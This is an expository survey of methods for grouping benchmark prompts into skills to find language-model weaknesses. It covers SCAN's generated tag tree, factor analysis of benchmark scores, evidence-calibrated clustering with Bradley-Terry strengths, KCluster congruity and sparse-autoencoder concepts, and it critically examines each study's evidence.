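EvalTree can only arrange the prompts a benchmark already has, so a skill that few prompts test gets a small branch and an unreliable score. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) build the tree first and then write prompts to fill it.

The method starts with a small handmade tree for each of six domains: writing, role-play, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4o tags a large set of real user requests, and a program inserts the tags into the tree one at a time. At each level, a language model is given the existing tags and either discards the new tag as a duplicate, adds it beside the others, or passes it down to one of them, where it repeats the process. "Thermodynamics", for example, might pass through "natural sciences" and "physics" before being added as a branch of physics. The model never has to process the whole tree at once. It later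 splits compound tags, merges duplicates and deletes rare ones.

To fill the tree, a language model writes new requests, each combining the tags of one real request with details from three others. Another model checks each new request's tags and quality. The finished collection has 3,343 prompts and 2,082 tags, with at least 19 prompts for every tag.

Five people each compared 20 pairs of prompts, one new and one real. They judged the new prompt better in 49% of cases and the real one better in 9%, and found the two about equally realistic. The new prompts are therefore usable, although 100 judgments provide little evidence about 2,082 tags.

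These prompts have no answer key, so a language model has to score the responses. Wang and colleagues have this judge compare three models' responses to a prompt and draw up weighted criteria from the differences. It then uses the criteria to score each response separately, with a baseline answer for reference. With this method, DeepSeek-R1, their main judge, agreed with people's preferences on 69.6% of 636 pairs of responses, up from 56.9%. The 69.6% came from the best ordering of the three responses, and the worst ordering gave 66.1%.

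The researchers then tested 21 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first overall but seventh in role-play. It ranked third in knowledge, but within engineering it ranked first in aerospace and eleventh in bioengineering. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B ranked tenth overall and second in coding.

SCAN flags a weakness when a model's rank on a tag is more than five places below its overall rank. Unlike EvalTree's fixed threshold, this rule ignores skills that are equally hard for every model. But it involves no statistical test. With 21 models and 2,082 tags, there are almost 44,000 comparisons, some based on only 19 prompts. Many of the flags are probably due to chance, and the bioengineering result is one of the most extreme the software found. Wang and colleagues don't report whether flagged weaknesses persist on new prompts, although their method could easily supply some.

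### One prompt, one branch

EvalTree gives each prompt a single skill phrase and therefore a single place in the tree. If a model fails the hydrogen question because it gets a unit conversion wrong, the failure counts against calculating product masses and every broader skill above it, but not against unit conversion, which may have a branch elsewhere. A skill that many prompts require but few have as their main skill, such as careful arithmetic, may have no branch.

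Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law of the Weakest Link* that real tasks often require several kinds of expertise at once, and Fang and colleagues also note that one task may draw on several capabilities. SCAN allows for this by giving each prompt many tags, such as a programming language and a type of task. For each tag to have 19 prompts, the average prompt must have about 12 tags.

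Counting several skills per prompt also makes the groups larger. Arda and colleagues first assigned each prompt to one of 100 groups by its main skill. Ten groups were empty, and 43% had fewer than ten prompts. When they used all of a prompt's skills, no group was empty, and the share of groups with fewer than ten prompts fell to 36%.

Placing each prompt on a single branch does have advantages. Each prompt counts once, so the groups at any split add up to the whole, and one failure doesn't count against every skill the prompt needs. CRAFT avoids the drawbacks of both approaches by placing each requirement of a rubric separately, but it only works for prompts that have rubrics.

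Without rubrics, an evaluator can use the tree to find possible weaknesses and then check each one against the whole benchmark. A language model reads every prompt and marks those that need the skill, as GPT-4o mini did in the tests above. The evaluated model's accuracy on all the marked prompts is a better estimate of its ability at the skill than its accuracy on the branch alone. The check takes one call per prompt for each weakness. TextDiff runs it for 20 candidate weaknesses, and on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree.

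## Grouping prompts by which models succeed on them

A matrix of which models solve which prompts provides evidence for grouping prompts without relying on a language model's description of each one, as skill labels do. If models that solve one prompt tend to solve another, and those that fail the first tend to fail the second, the two prompts probably demand something in common. For example, a chemistry question and a geography question that both need unit conversions may favour the same models, while two chemistry questions can favour different ones.

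The simplest methods that group by results work with whole benchmarks, because a model's average score on a benchmark is much less noisy than its result on one prompt.

### Tables of low rank

Suppose that every model has just two abilities, calculation and recall, and that each task draws on them in fixed proportions. Arithmetic needs only calculation, and naming capitals needs only recall. Chemistry is two thirds calculation and one third recall, and geography is the reverse. If the abilities of models A, B and C are (90, 30), (30, 90) and (60, 90), their scores are:

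| Model | Arithmetic | Capitals | Chemistry | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The **rank** of a table is the smallest number of abilities per model that can reproduce it in this way. This table has rank 2. A fourth model that scored 60 on arithmetic and 30 on capitals would have to score 50 on chemistry and 40 on geography, so nobody would need to run those two tests. A large table has low rank if a few abilities explain its many columns.

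Real scores never fit exactly. **Factor analysis** therefore adds an error term:

score of model *m* on task *b* = Σ θₘₖ λᵦₖ + error, summed over the factors *k*.

Here θₘₖ is the model's ability on factor *k*, and the loading λᵦₖ measures how strongly the task depends on that factor. The method fits the loadings to reproduce the correlations between tasks. If two tasks have loadings of 0.85 and 0.81 on the same factor and none on the others, their scores should correlate at 0.85 × 0.81 ≈ 0.69.

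Different sets of factors can fit the same scores equally well. The scores in the table above could be explained by each model's calculation and recall skills, or by its overall level and how much better it is at calculation than at recall. Researchers usually prefer the set in which each task depends on few factors, because it is easier to interpret.

### Eight factors behind 44 tasks

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Eight factors accounted for at least 62% of the variation in every task. They summarize the 2,640 scores with 832 numbers, made up of eight abilities per model and eight loadings per task. The peer-reviewed journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the paper in July 2026.

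Some similar tasks load on different factors. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases loads at 0.85 on a factor for general language understanding, while deciding whether a sentence answers a question loads at 0.92 on another. Other tasks load on the same factor despite being dissimilar, such as answering questions about a passage and summarising a news story in one sentence.

Two language models named the factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings, but the evidence for some of the names is weak. The "social and ethical judgment" factor has no loading above 0.38, and its highest loadings are for detecting toxic comments and for MMLU. Difficulty also appears to shape the factors. Maimon and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase task and a task about legal contracts share a factor because both are fairly easy.

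The factors themselves are reasonably stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change.

To test whether the factors apply to new tasks, Maimon and colleagues left out one task at a time and fitted the factors to the other 43. They ran 12 varied models on the left-out task, used those scores to estimate its loadings, and predicted the scores of the other 48 models. On tasks that resembled others in the table, predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.85 on average. Errors were larger on unusual tasks, such as bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

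This is useful for someone who wants to rank 60 models after running 12 of them. It is weaker evidence that there are eight separate skills, because models that are good at most tasks would also be good at the missing one. Also, 12 scores are not many for estimating eight loadings.

The factors fitted newer models less well. When the researchers derived the factors from 48 earlier models, the error in reconstructing scores was 0.10 for those models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newest ones. The earlier models had an advantage because they helped define the factors, but that probably explains little of the gap, because the error was also about 0.10 in a separate test that left out one model at a time.

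### How many abilities are there?

The number of factors is very different in other tables. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors (rank 2) gave the best predictions of scores that had been hidden, and explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with no gaps. Earlier studies of other collections reported three factors, or one dominant factor and a smaller second one.

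The number of factors depends partly on how researchers choose it. Maimon and colleagues used several criteria, including adding factors until they explained 85% of the variation, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number that gave the best predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table was also three quarters empty, and data that sparse may not be enough to detect a third factor even if one exists.

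Most of these studies find that one general factor is much larger than the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.79 between scores on benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between scores on benchmarks in different categories. Knowing that two benchmarks both test mathematics therefore helps only a little in predicting how closely their scores will agree.

The second factor may reflect developers' priorities as much as skills. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are strong at agentic tasks from those that are strong at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

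Two tasks can end up in the same group because they require the same ability or because the same developers worked on both. The scores look much the same in either case. But a group formed for the second reason would stop predicting well once a developer improved a model on one task without improving it on the other.

### The model-size objection

A general factor might only reflect model size. Bigger models tend to do better on everything, which would make all benchmarks correlate even if they shared no skill. Kearns (2026) tested this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

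In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded most heavily on it. The logarithm of parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for model size.

That claim is too strong, because size leaves over half of those differences unexplained. When Kearns also removed the effect of size from every subtask score, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component shrank by only about a fifth. Much of the general factor therefore remains among models of the same size. Some of it may reflect the quality or amount of training data, which parameter counts don't measure.

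The thesis proposes a **structured capabilities model**, which includes size explicitly:

ability of model *m* on factor *k* = *w*ₖ log(size of *m*) + residual.

Abilities then determine benchmark scores through loadings and an error term, as before. Kearns also transforms each score *s* to log[(*s* − *g*)/(1 − *s*)], where *g* is the score from guessing. The transformation stretches differences near the bottom and top of the scale, where scores change slowly as models grow.

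The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Transforming the scores was enough on its own to break up the dominant factor, since a version that did this without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The three new factors are still related to size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the differences on each. Adding size did improve two standard measures of model fit that penalize complexity.

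Kearns then predicted scores on each subtask from factors fitted to the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't separate skills from measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The remedy also can't be used for many proprietary models, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

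The general factor shows which models are better overall, whether it is size or general ability. It does not show which prompts need different skills, so useful groups have to explain differences in performance that an overall ranking does not.

Groups of whole tasks are also too coarse for most of the purposes described so far. Maimon and colleagues give MMLU a single column in their table, although it covers 57 subjects, and leave the analysis of individual prompts to future work. Multidimensional item response theory analyses individual prompts by using right and wrong answers to estimate several abilities per model.

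### Evidence-calibrated clustering

Results on single prompts are noisy, and running every model on every prompt is expensive. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) therefore combines a few results per prompt with the prompt's wording. Its method, ECC, groups prompts that are close in meaning and on which the same models tend to win.

The results are pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two models gave the better response to a prompt. By default, ECC uses seven per prompt and excludes ties. To summarise them, it uses the **Bradley-Terry model**, which gives every competitor a strength θ. The probability that model *j* beats model *i* is

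P(*j* beats *i*) = σ(θⱼ − θᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing.

Public leaderboards often fit one set of strengths to all prompts. ECC fits a separate set for each group, so a model can be strong in one group and weak in another. Each group *k* also has a centre *c*ₖ in the space of embeddings. The **combined loss** measures how badly prompt *q* fits group *k*:

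loss(*q*, *k*) = comparison loss − λ × cosine similarity of *q* and *c*ₖ.

The comparison loss is the average of −log P over the prompt's comparisons, where P is the probability of the actual result under the group's strengths. It is small when the models with higher strengths in the group won. The constant λ, normally 3, sets how much the prompt's wording counts in the grouping. The groups would depend only on results if λ were 0, and only on the text if λ were very large.

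A prompt can belong partly to several groups. Its memberships *r* add up to 1:

*r*(*q*, *k*) = exp(−loss(*q*, *k*)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−loss(*q*, *j*)/T).

The temperature T, normally 0.1, controls how evenly the memberships spread across groups. At 0.1, memberships are often close to 0% or 100%. For example, with two groups, a difference of 0.3 in the combined loss gives memberships of 95% and 5%.

ECC starts with random memberships and a chosen number of groups, normally 30. It then repeats three updates:

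1. It moves each group's centre to the average of all the prompt embeddings, weighted by membership, and rescales it to length 1.
2. It refits each group's Bradley-Terry strengths, giving more weight to comparisons on prompts with a higher membership.
3. It recalculates every prompt's memberships from the new centres and strengths.

The updates stop when the memberships and centres barely change, which took at most 32 rounds on the three main benchmarks. Together they minimise

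Σ *r*(*q*, *k*) × loss(*q*, *k*) + T Σ *r*(*q*, *k*) log *r*(*q*, *k*),

with both sums over all prompts and groups. Without the second term, every prompt would belong entirely to its best group. Wu and colleagues prove that no update can increase this total, so it settles at a limit. As with K-means, the limit may not be the best possible grouping and can depend on the random start.

### One membership update

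Suppose there are two groups, one of calculations and one of recall questions, many of them about chemistry. P2, the question about burning hydrogen, is worded more like the recall questions. The only comparison so far is that model A beat model B.

| | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of A, B and C | 1, 0, 0.5 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Comparison loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
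| Cosine similarity to P2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Combined loss | 0.31 − 1.80 = −1.49 | 1.31 − 2.40 = −1.09 |
| Membership | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The losses differ by 0.4. Dividing by the temperature gives 4, and e⁴ ≈ 55, so the calculation group gets about 55 times the membership of the recall group. Without the one comparison, the losses would depend on the wording alone. They would be −1.80 and −2.40, and P2 would belong to the recall group with a membership of 0.998.

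For an unseen prompt, ECC calculates memberships in the same way but keeps the centres and strengths fixed. It then averages the groups' predictions:

P(*j* beats *i* on *q*) = Σ *r*(*q*, *k*) σ(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ), summed over the groups *k*.

C's chance of beating B is 62% based on the calculation group and 50% based on the recall group. The weighted average is 62% with the comparison and 50% without it.

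By default, Wu and colleagues collect one such comparison, which they call a probe, for every prompt they test. Two randomly chosen models answer the prompt, and a judge picks the better response. Because the comparison loss is an average, this single result counts as much as a training prompt's seven comparisons combined.

### Results by type of evidence

Wu and colleagues tested ECC on prompts with scored responses from SPROUT (13 models), RouterBench (11 models) and the Open LLM Leaderboard (16 models). They formed groups from 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage by which ECC, grouping by embeddings alone, and grouping by comparisons alone each reduced the comparison loss relative to one overall ranking of the models.

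| Benchmark | Evidence on the test prompt | Embedding groups | Comparison groups | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | Text | 10.45 | 8.72 | 11.55 |
| SPROUT | One comparison | 8.04 | 17.67 | 17.32 |
| SPROUT | Both | 13.98 | 25.01 | 26.15 |
| RouterBench | Text | 6.84 | 1.93 | 8.25 |
| RouterBench | One comparison | 5.19 | 24.74 | 24.19 |
| RouterBench | Both | 8.39 | 28.31 | 31.05 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Text | 0.66 | −0.05 | 1.25 |
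| Open LLM Leaderboard | One comparison | 1.88 | 20.15 | 19.81 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Both | 1.82 | 20.96 | 21.04 |

The paper's main reported gain over embedding groups, 18.02 points, is the average difference when both methods have the prompt's text and one comparison. With the text alone, ECC leads by only 1.10, 1.41 and 0.59 points. An evaluator predicting how models will do on a prompt that none of them has answered should expect the smaller improvement.

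The test prompt's text is still useful when a comparison is available. Adding it raises ECC's gain by 5.64 points on average, though by only 1.23 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When both are available, using wording to form the groups matters less, since ECC beats groups formed only from comparisons by just 1.14, 2.74 and 0.08 points. Using wording mainly helps to connect results with text, because groups formed only from comparisons are hard to recognise from a new prompt's wording, and on the Open LLM Leaderboard they did slightly worse than a single ranking.

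### Why one comparison helps so much

The large gains may come partly from the way the test works. In the invented result matrix, A and C solve P2 and B doesn't. An evaluator who knows that A beat B on P2 can infer that B's answer is wrong, so C can only beat B or tie with it. Because the test excludes ties, the evaluator can predict that C beats B without knowing anything about skills.

This happens whenever a benchmark marks answers simply as right or wrong. Suppose that six of 11 models solve a prompt. Then 30 comparisons (6 × 5) have a winner, and knowing the winner of one determines the winners of the nine others that involve either of the same two models. If ten of the 11 models solve the prompt, knowing one winner determines all the others. With finer scores, one result reveals less about the others, but a model that beat one rival is still more likely to beat another.

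The same comparison helped the embedding groups little, so ECC's groups do contain win-loss patterns that the embedding groups lack. But those patterns could partly reflect which models happened to answer a prompt correctly, rather than a skill that many prompts share. A useful baseline would adjust the single overall ranking directly for the known comparison, without any groups.

ECC achieved most of its gain with about three comparisons per training prompt, and it worked best with 20 to 50 groups. Adding more comparisons on the test prompt, up to six, kept improving the predictions. The gains remained strong even when the researchers replaced a fifth of the comparison outcomes with coin flips.

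Wu and colleagues also formed 30 groups from MMLU-Pro and tested them on competition mathematics, where ECC reduced the loss by 20.8% and embedding groups by 2.5%. This test again used one comparison per prompt, so it doesn't show that ECC can assign unfamiliar prompts to groups from their text alone.

### Human labels and Prompt-to-Leaderboard

ECC also beat human-assigned subject labels on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH, by an average of 17.64 points. This evaluation is less fair than the one against embedding groups, because ECC used a comparison on every test prompt, while the human-label method used only the label. Wu and colleagues explain that the human-label method doesn't need a comparison to assign a prompt to a group, since the label already does that. But the comparison also gave ECC information about the answers that the human-label method didn't have.

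On the same three datasets, ECC beat the embedding groups by 17.99 points. The human labels were therefore slightly better on average than the embedding groups, even though the embedding groups had the extra comparison. On MMLU, however, separate rankings for the 57 subjects did worse than one overall ranking, possibly because having fewer comparisons per subject made them too noisy.

**Prompt-to-Leaderboard** doesn't group prompts. It trains a language model to predict the Bradley-Terry strength of every model being ranked from the prompt itself, so each prompt gets its own leaderboard. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version on the same comparisons as ECC. It did worse than ECC on all three benchmarks, and worse than a single overall ranking on two of them.

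ECC again had the advantage of a comparison on the test prompt. But on those two benchmarks it improved on the overall ranking even when it used text alone, so it would have won there without the comparison. Training a language model to predict strengths probably takes more than seven comparisons per prompt.

Wu and colleagues also used ECC to choose a model for each prompt. The chosen models' responses scored 16.6% higher on average than those of models chosen with embedding groups. In practice, the user would have to pay for two models' responses to each prompt and a judgment between them before ECC made its choice. In another test, ECC ranked a newly added model from 100 comparisons, with a gain 16.3 points larger than that of embedding groups. Groups based only on comparisons did about as well.

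### How little the text groups and result groups agree

If wording were a good guide to which models succeed, embedding groups and comparison groups would contain mostly the same prompts. The **adjusted Rand index** measures this. It considers every pair of prompts and counts how often two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. It then corrects for chance:

index = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

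The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The six invented prompts make 15 pairs. Grouping by topic gives {P1, P2, P4} and {P3, P5, P6}, while grouping by skill gives {P1, P2, P3} and {P4, P5, P6}. The two groupings put the same two pairs together and keep the same five pairs apart, so they agree on 7 of the 15 pairs. Random groupings with these group sizes would agree on 7.8 pairs on average. The index is therefore (7 − 7.8)/(15 − 7.8) ≈ −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

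With 20 groups, the index between the embedding groups and the comparison groups was 0.021, so similar wording barely predicted which prompts the comparison method would group together. ECC's groups agreed more with both, with an index of 0.108 against the embedding groups and 0.187 against the comparison groups.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. A prompt grouped using seven comparisons can easily end up in the wrong group, so two sets of comparison groups built from different comparisons might not agree very well either. The agreement between two such sets would be the right figure to compare with 0.021.

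Wu and colleagues checked whether model rankings were consistent within each group by dividing the group's prompts into five parts and ranking the models separately on each. The rankings agreed better in ECC's groups than in embedding groups. But ECC forms groups to make their comparisons consistent, so some of this better agreement is to be expected if the rankings use the same comparisons.

One example shows how the regrouping works. Two embedding groups separated chemistry and biochemistry from materials science. ECC drew on the same questions for two of its own groups but divided them differently. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 summarise the overlaps and checked its summaries. In their interpretation, one ECC group asks how a change affects an outcome, and the other asks for a design or procedure that meets certain requirements:

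| Topic | Predicting an effect | Designing under constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biochemistry | How the concentration of reactants affects the rate of a reaction | Targeting the cell walls of one class of bacteria |
| Materials science | How the size of a quantum dot affects its optical properties | Optimising the printing conditions for a polymer |

Topic labels miss this kind of division, and different models could plausibly be better at each group. But the boundary is less clear than the summaries suggest. The design group also includes a question about how a polymer's crystallinity affects its mechanical properties, which is much like the question about quantum dots. Both groups also contain questions that call for molecular simulations.

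The instructions also required GPT-5.2 to name at least one hidden capability for each set of prompts, so it would have named one even for a random set. Giving it random halves of one embedding group would show how often it finds convincing differences where there are none.

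## Grouping prompts by a model's probabilities, activations and gradients

Researchers can group prompts that produce similar measurements inside a model. This avoids having a language model compress everything it detects in a prompt into a short label. They have used the probabilities that a model assigns to text, its **activations** (the numbers its layers compute as it processes the prompt) and its **gradients** (how much a small change to each parameter would change the model's error). The measurements can come from a small open model even if the evaluator wants to test a different one.

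### Training runs and gradients

The clearest case for grouping prompts by more than their wording comes from an experiment on puzzles with known skills. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, used puzzles that set each letter in a chain to 0 or 1, such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y". Each puzzle asks for one letter's value, and the skill depends on that letter's position in the chain, from first to fifth. The puzzles all look much alike, so their wording is a poor guide to the skill.

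The researchers used K-means to sort 500 puzzles, 100 for each skill, and counted how many landed in the right group:

| Basis for grouping | Correctly grouped |
|---|---|
| General-purpose text embedding | 23.9% |
| Model's activations before training on the puzzles | 24.8% to 25.2% |
| Model's activations after training on the puzzles | 38.4% |
| Loss histories | 61.0% |

Random groups would score about 20%, or slightly more if the groups were matched to skills in the most favourable way. The loss histories came from ten training runs, each with a different random mix of skills. The researchers recorded the model's error on every puzzle at 120 points in each run, which gave 1,200 numbers per puzzle. Puzzles that need the same skill tend to become easier at the same time. The model at each recorded point is in effect a separate model, so grouping by loss history amounts to grouping by results,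 with 1,200 rows in the result matrix.

The 61.0% figure is probably optimistic for ordinary data. The researchers varied the mix of skills between runs, which would have helped to separate the loss histories. To do this, they had to know which skill each training puzzle needed, so an evaluator with unlabelled prompts couldn't do the same.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) grouped a model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients. They proposed that models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and reasoned that predictions using the same internal parts of a model should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that a 19-million-parameter model had predicted confidently and correctly, and divided them into 400 groups. In one group, the model had to continue a numerical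 sequence by adding one. In most groups, the predicted token was always the same, though usually for a coherent reason.

This method puts each prediction in one group, although Michaud and colleagues suspect that most predictions draw on several quanta. It also takes a lot of computing resources, because a gradient has one number for every parameter. Even for this tiny model, 10,000 gradients contain 190 billion numbers. The researchers call the method "neither very principled nor scalable", and they didn't try it on benchmark prompts.

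Later methods for grouping benchmark prompts mostly avoid gradients and special training runs. Wu and colleagues' method, ECC, compares finished models instead of stages of training. Probabilities and activations take even less computation to obtain, because a model produces both whenever it processes a text.

### KCluster: questions that make each other more probable

Teachers need skill groups too, to track what their students have learned. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2025), in *KCluster*, group exam questions on the assumption that two questions which could plausibly appear on the same worksheet test the same skill. They measure this with **congruity**, which is high if seeing one question makes the other more probable. For questions *s* and *t*,

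Δ(*s*, *t*) = log P(*s* | *t*) − log P(*s*)

congruity(*s*, *t*) = ½ [Δ(*s*, *t*) + Δ(*t*, *s*)].

P(*s*) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of *s*, including its answer, and P(*s* | *t*) is the probability when *t* comes first. To calculate P(*s* | *t*), the program presents *t* as "Exercise 1" and *s* as "Exercise 2", then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in *s*. The formula averages both orders because the model's estimates depend on which question comes first.

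Suppose the log probability of P2, the question about burning hydrogen, is −60 alone and −52 after P1, the question about the molar mass of glucose, and that the log probability of P1 rises from −30 alone to −24 after P2. The increases are 8 and 6, so the congruity is their average, 7. An increase of 7 in log probability makes a question about 1,100 times more probable (e⁷).

Wei and colleagues used Phi-2, an open Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. They needed an open model because OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

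Congruity captures more than shared skill, because two questions can also make each other more probable when they share a topic, a format or a turn of phrase. Groups drawn from several benchmarks might therefore reflect the benchmarks' formats. Wei and colleagues argue that the subtraction cancels the effect of length, but it cancels only part of it, because a longer question has more words whose probability the other question can raise.

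The clustering step uses **affinity propagation**, which picks one question to represent each group. Every question starts as a candidate. The algorithm repeatedly updates two numbers for each pair of questions: how well the second would represent the first compared with other candidates, and how much support the second has from the other questions. It stops when the representatives no longer change. The evaluator sets how readily a question can become a representative, which affects the number of groups but doesn't fix it.

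To give the groups readable names, Phi-2 writes a short phrase for the concept each question tests. Each group takes the phrase written for its representative question.

### The test on student data

The researchers first compared KCluster's groups with skills that experts had assigned, using the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement. On 10,701 school questions from the ScienceQA benchmark, KCluster scored 0.66, slightly below the 0.69 for groups based on embeddings from the same model. On questions from two runs of a university course in designing online lessons, KCluster scored 0.46 and 0.44, while the embedding-based groups scored 0.35 both times.

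A stronger test asks whether the groups help predict answers. The two course runs provided about 86,000 attempts by 80 students. For each set of skill groups, the researchers fitted a standard model of learning:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + Σ (β + γ*T*), summed over the question's skills.

Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is how easy the skill is, γ is how fast students learn it, and *T* is how often this student has practised it. The researchers hid a third of the questions at a time and predicted the students' answers to them. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual results (lower is better):

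| Skill groups | 2022 course | 2023 course |
|---|---|---|
| One skill for all questions | 0.4264 | 0.4141 |
| Best expert list | 0.4236 | 0.4088 |
| Embedding groups | 0.4232 | 0.4108 |
| KCluster | 0.4227 | 0.4071 |

KCluster beat the best expert list by only 0.0009 in one year and 0.0017 in the other. But the expert lists were only slightly better than treating everything as one skill, and KCluster's improvement over that baseline was about a third larger than theirs in both years. Both leads over the experts were statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treated 50 random divisions of the same data as independent.

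The groups also helped to explain why students in the 2022 course seemed to learn nothing from practising a skill that the experts had called "apply evidence". KCluster split the skill's questions into four groups, and on two of them the error rate fell almost to zero after four attempts. The researchers reported a significant improvement for only this one of 14 such skills, so the example doesn't show how often the method can reveal learning in this way.

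These tests involved people, who learn as they practise. A language model normally doesn't learn from one benchmark prompt to the next, so the γ*T* term would drop out. The experiment doesn't show whether KCluster's groups would separate the strengths of different language models.

### Splitting activations into concepts

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of components, called concepts, using only a few at a time. Another language model names each concept based on the texts in which it is most active.

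Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these concepts as overlapping groups. A prompt belongs to each concept in proportion to *a*, the concept's average activation over the prompt's tokens. If *m* is the evaluated model's result on a prompt, from 0 to 1, its score on a concept is

Σ *ma* / Σ *a*, summed over the benchmark's prompts.

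Suppose a concept for unit conversion has activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on P1, P2 and P3, and zero on the other invented prompts. Model B solves only P1 of these three, so its weighted score for the concept is 0.2/1.0, or 20%. This is lower than its plain average of 33% on the three prompts because it fails P2, where the concept is most active.

The method also measures how well a benchmark covers each concept. Coverage is the concept's total activation in the benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts, so 1 is average. To combine benchmarks, the researchers average the scores and give each benchmark equal weight.

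### Gaps in the benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Of tens of thousands of concepts, 314 were missing from all ten benchmarks. The missing concepts included an assistant explaining its limitations and an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

These gaps may reflect the method more than the benchmarks. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts in the ten benchmarks, whereas an assistant explains its limitations in its responses. When they analyzed Chatbot Arena with responses included, rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered concepts, which gives the finding some support.

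Gaps in subject matter are easier to check. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, the concepts for Cuba and military conflict almost never appeared together in MMLU. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, had very low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool.

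A French benchmark could cover a topic and still appear to lack it, because a concept that detects the topic in English may not respond to it in French. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a concept that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 99%. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 64%, and the concept didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

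### Gaps in the models

Llama scored worst on concepts such as politely rejecting requests, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. It scored best on concepts such as loops in programming and an assistant's commitment to help. Bohacek and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards pleasing the user, which would fit earlier findings about language models. But each concept's score comes from the prompts that activate it, and most of those prompts don't ask the model to reject anything. The researchers also acknowledge that a concept can score badly because it is active on hard prompts.

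They count a concept as a model gap only if its score is practically zero, and they report more than 8,000 such gaps for Llama. A score that low means almost all of the concept's activation fell on prompts the model failed, which can easily happen by chance if the concept is active on only a few prompts.

The researchers checked their results against AutoDetect, a tool that uses language models to write test questions and look for failures. For Llama, AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories. The concept scores flagged 42 of those 43, but they also flagged all 73 of the other categories. For a second model, Gemma 2 2B, the scores flagged all 116. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the method can tell weaknesses from strengths.

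In another check, the researchers wrote a new logic puzzle about two people because Qwen3-4B had a low score on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". The model answered correctly in eight of ten runs when the people had no names and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The test also had no version with English names, so any names might have had the same effect.

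The scores are at least stable. When the researchers repeatedly removed a random fifth of the prompts, Llama's concept scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Analysing Llama's results with Gemma's autoencoder produced similar broad themes, but the individual concepts didn't match one to one.

### Can the concepts be trusted?

Bohacek and colleagues prefer these concepts to ordinary embeddings partly because the concepts are easier to interpret, but their automatically generated names can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a concept that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 98.9% but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even an accurate name may not describe a skill. For one model, EvalTree listed Vieta's formulas as a weakness, while the weaknesses identified from concept scores included "multi-digit numbers" and C# code with curly braces.

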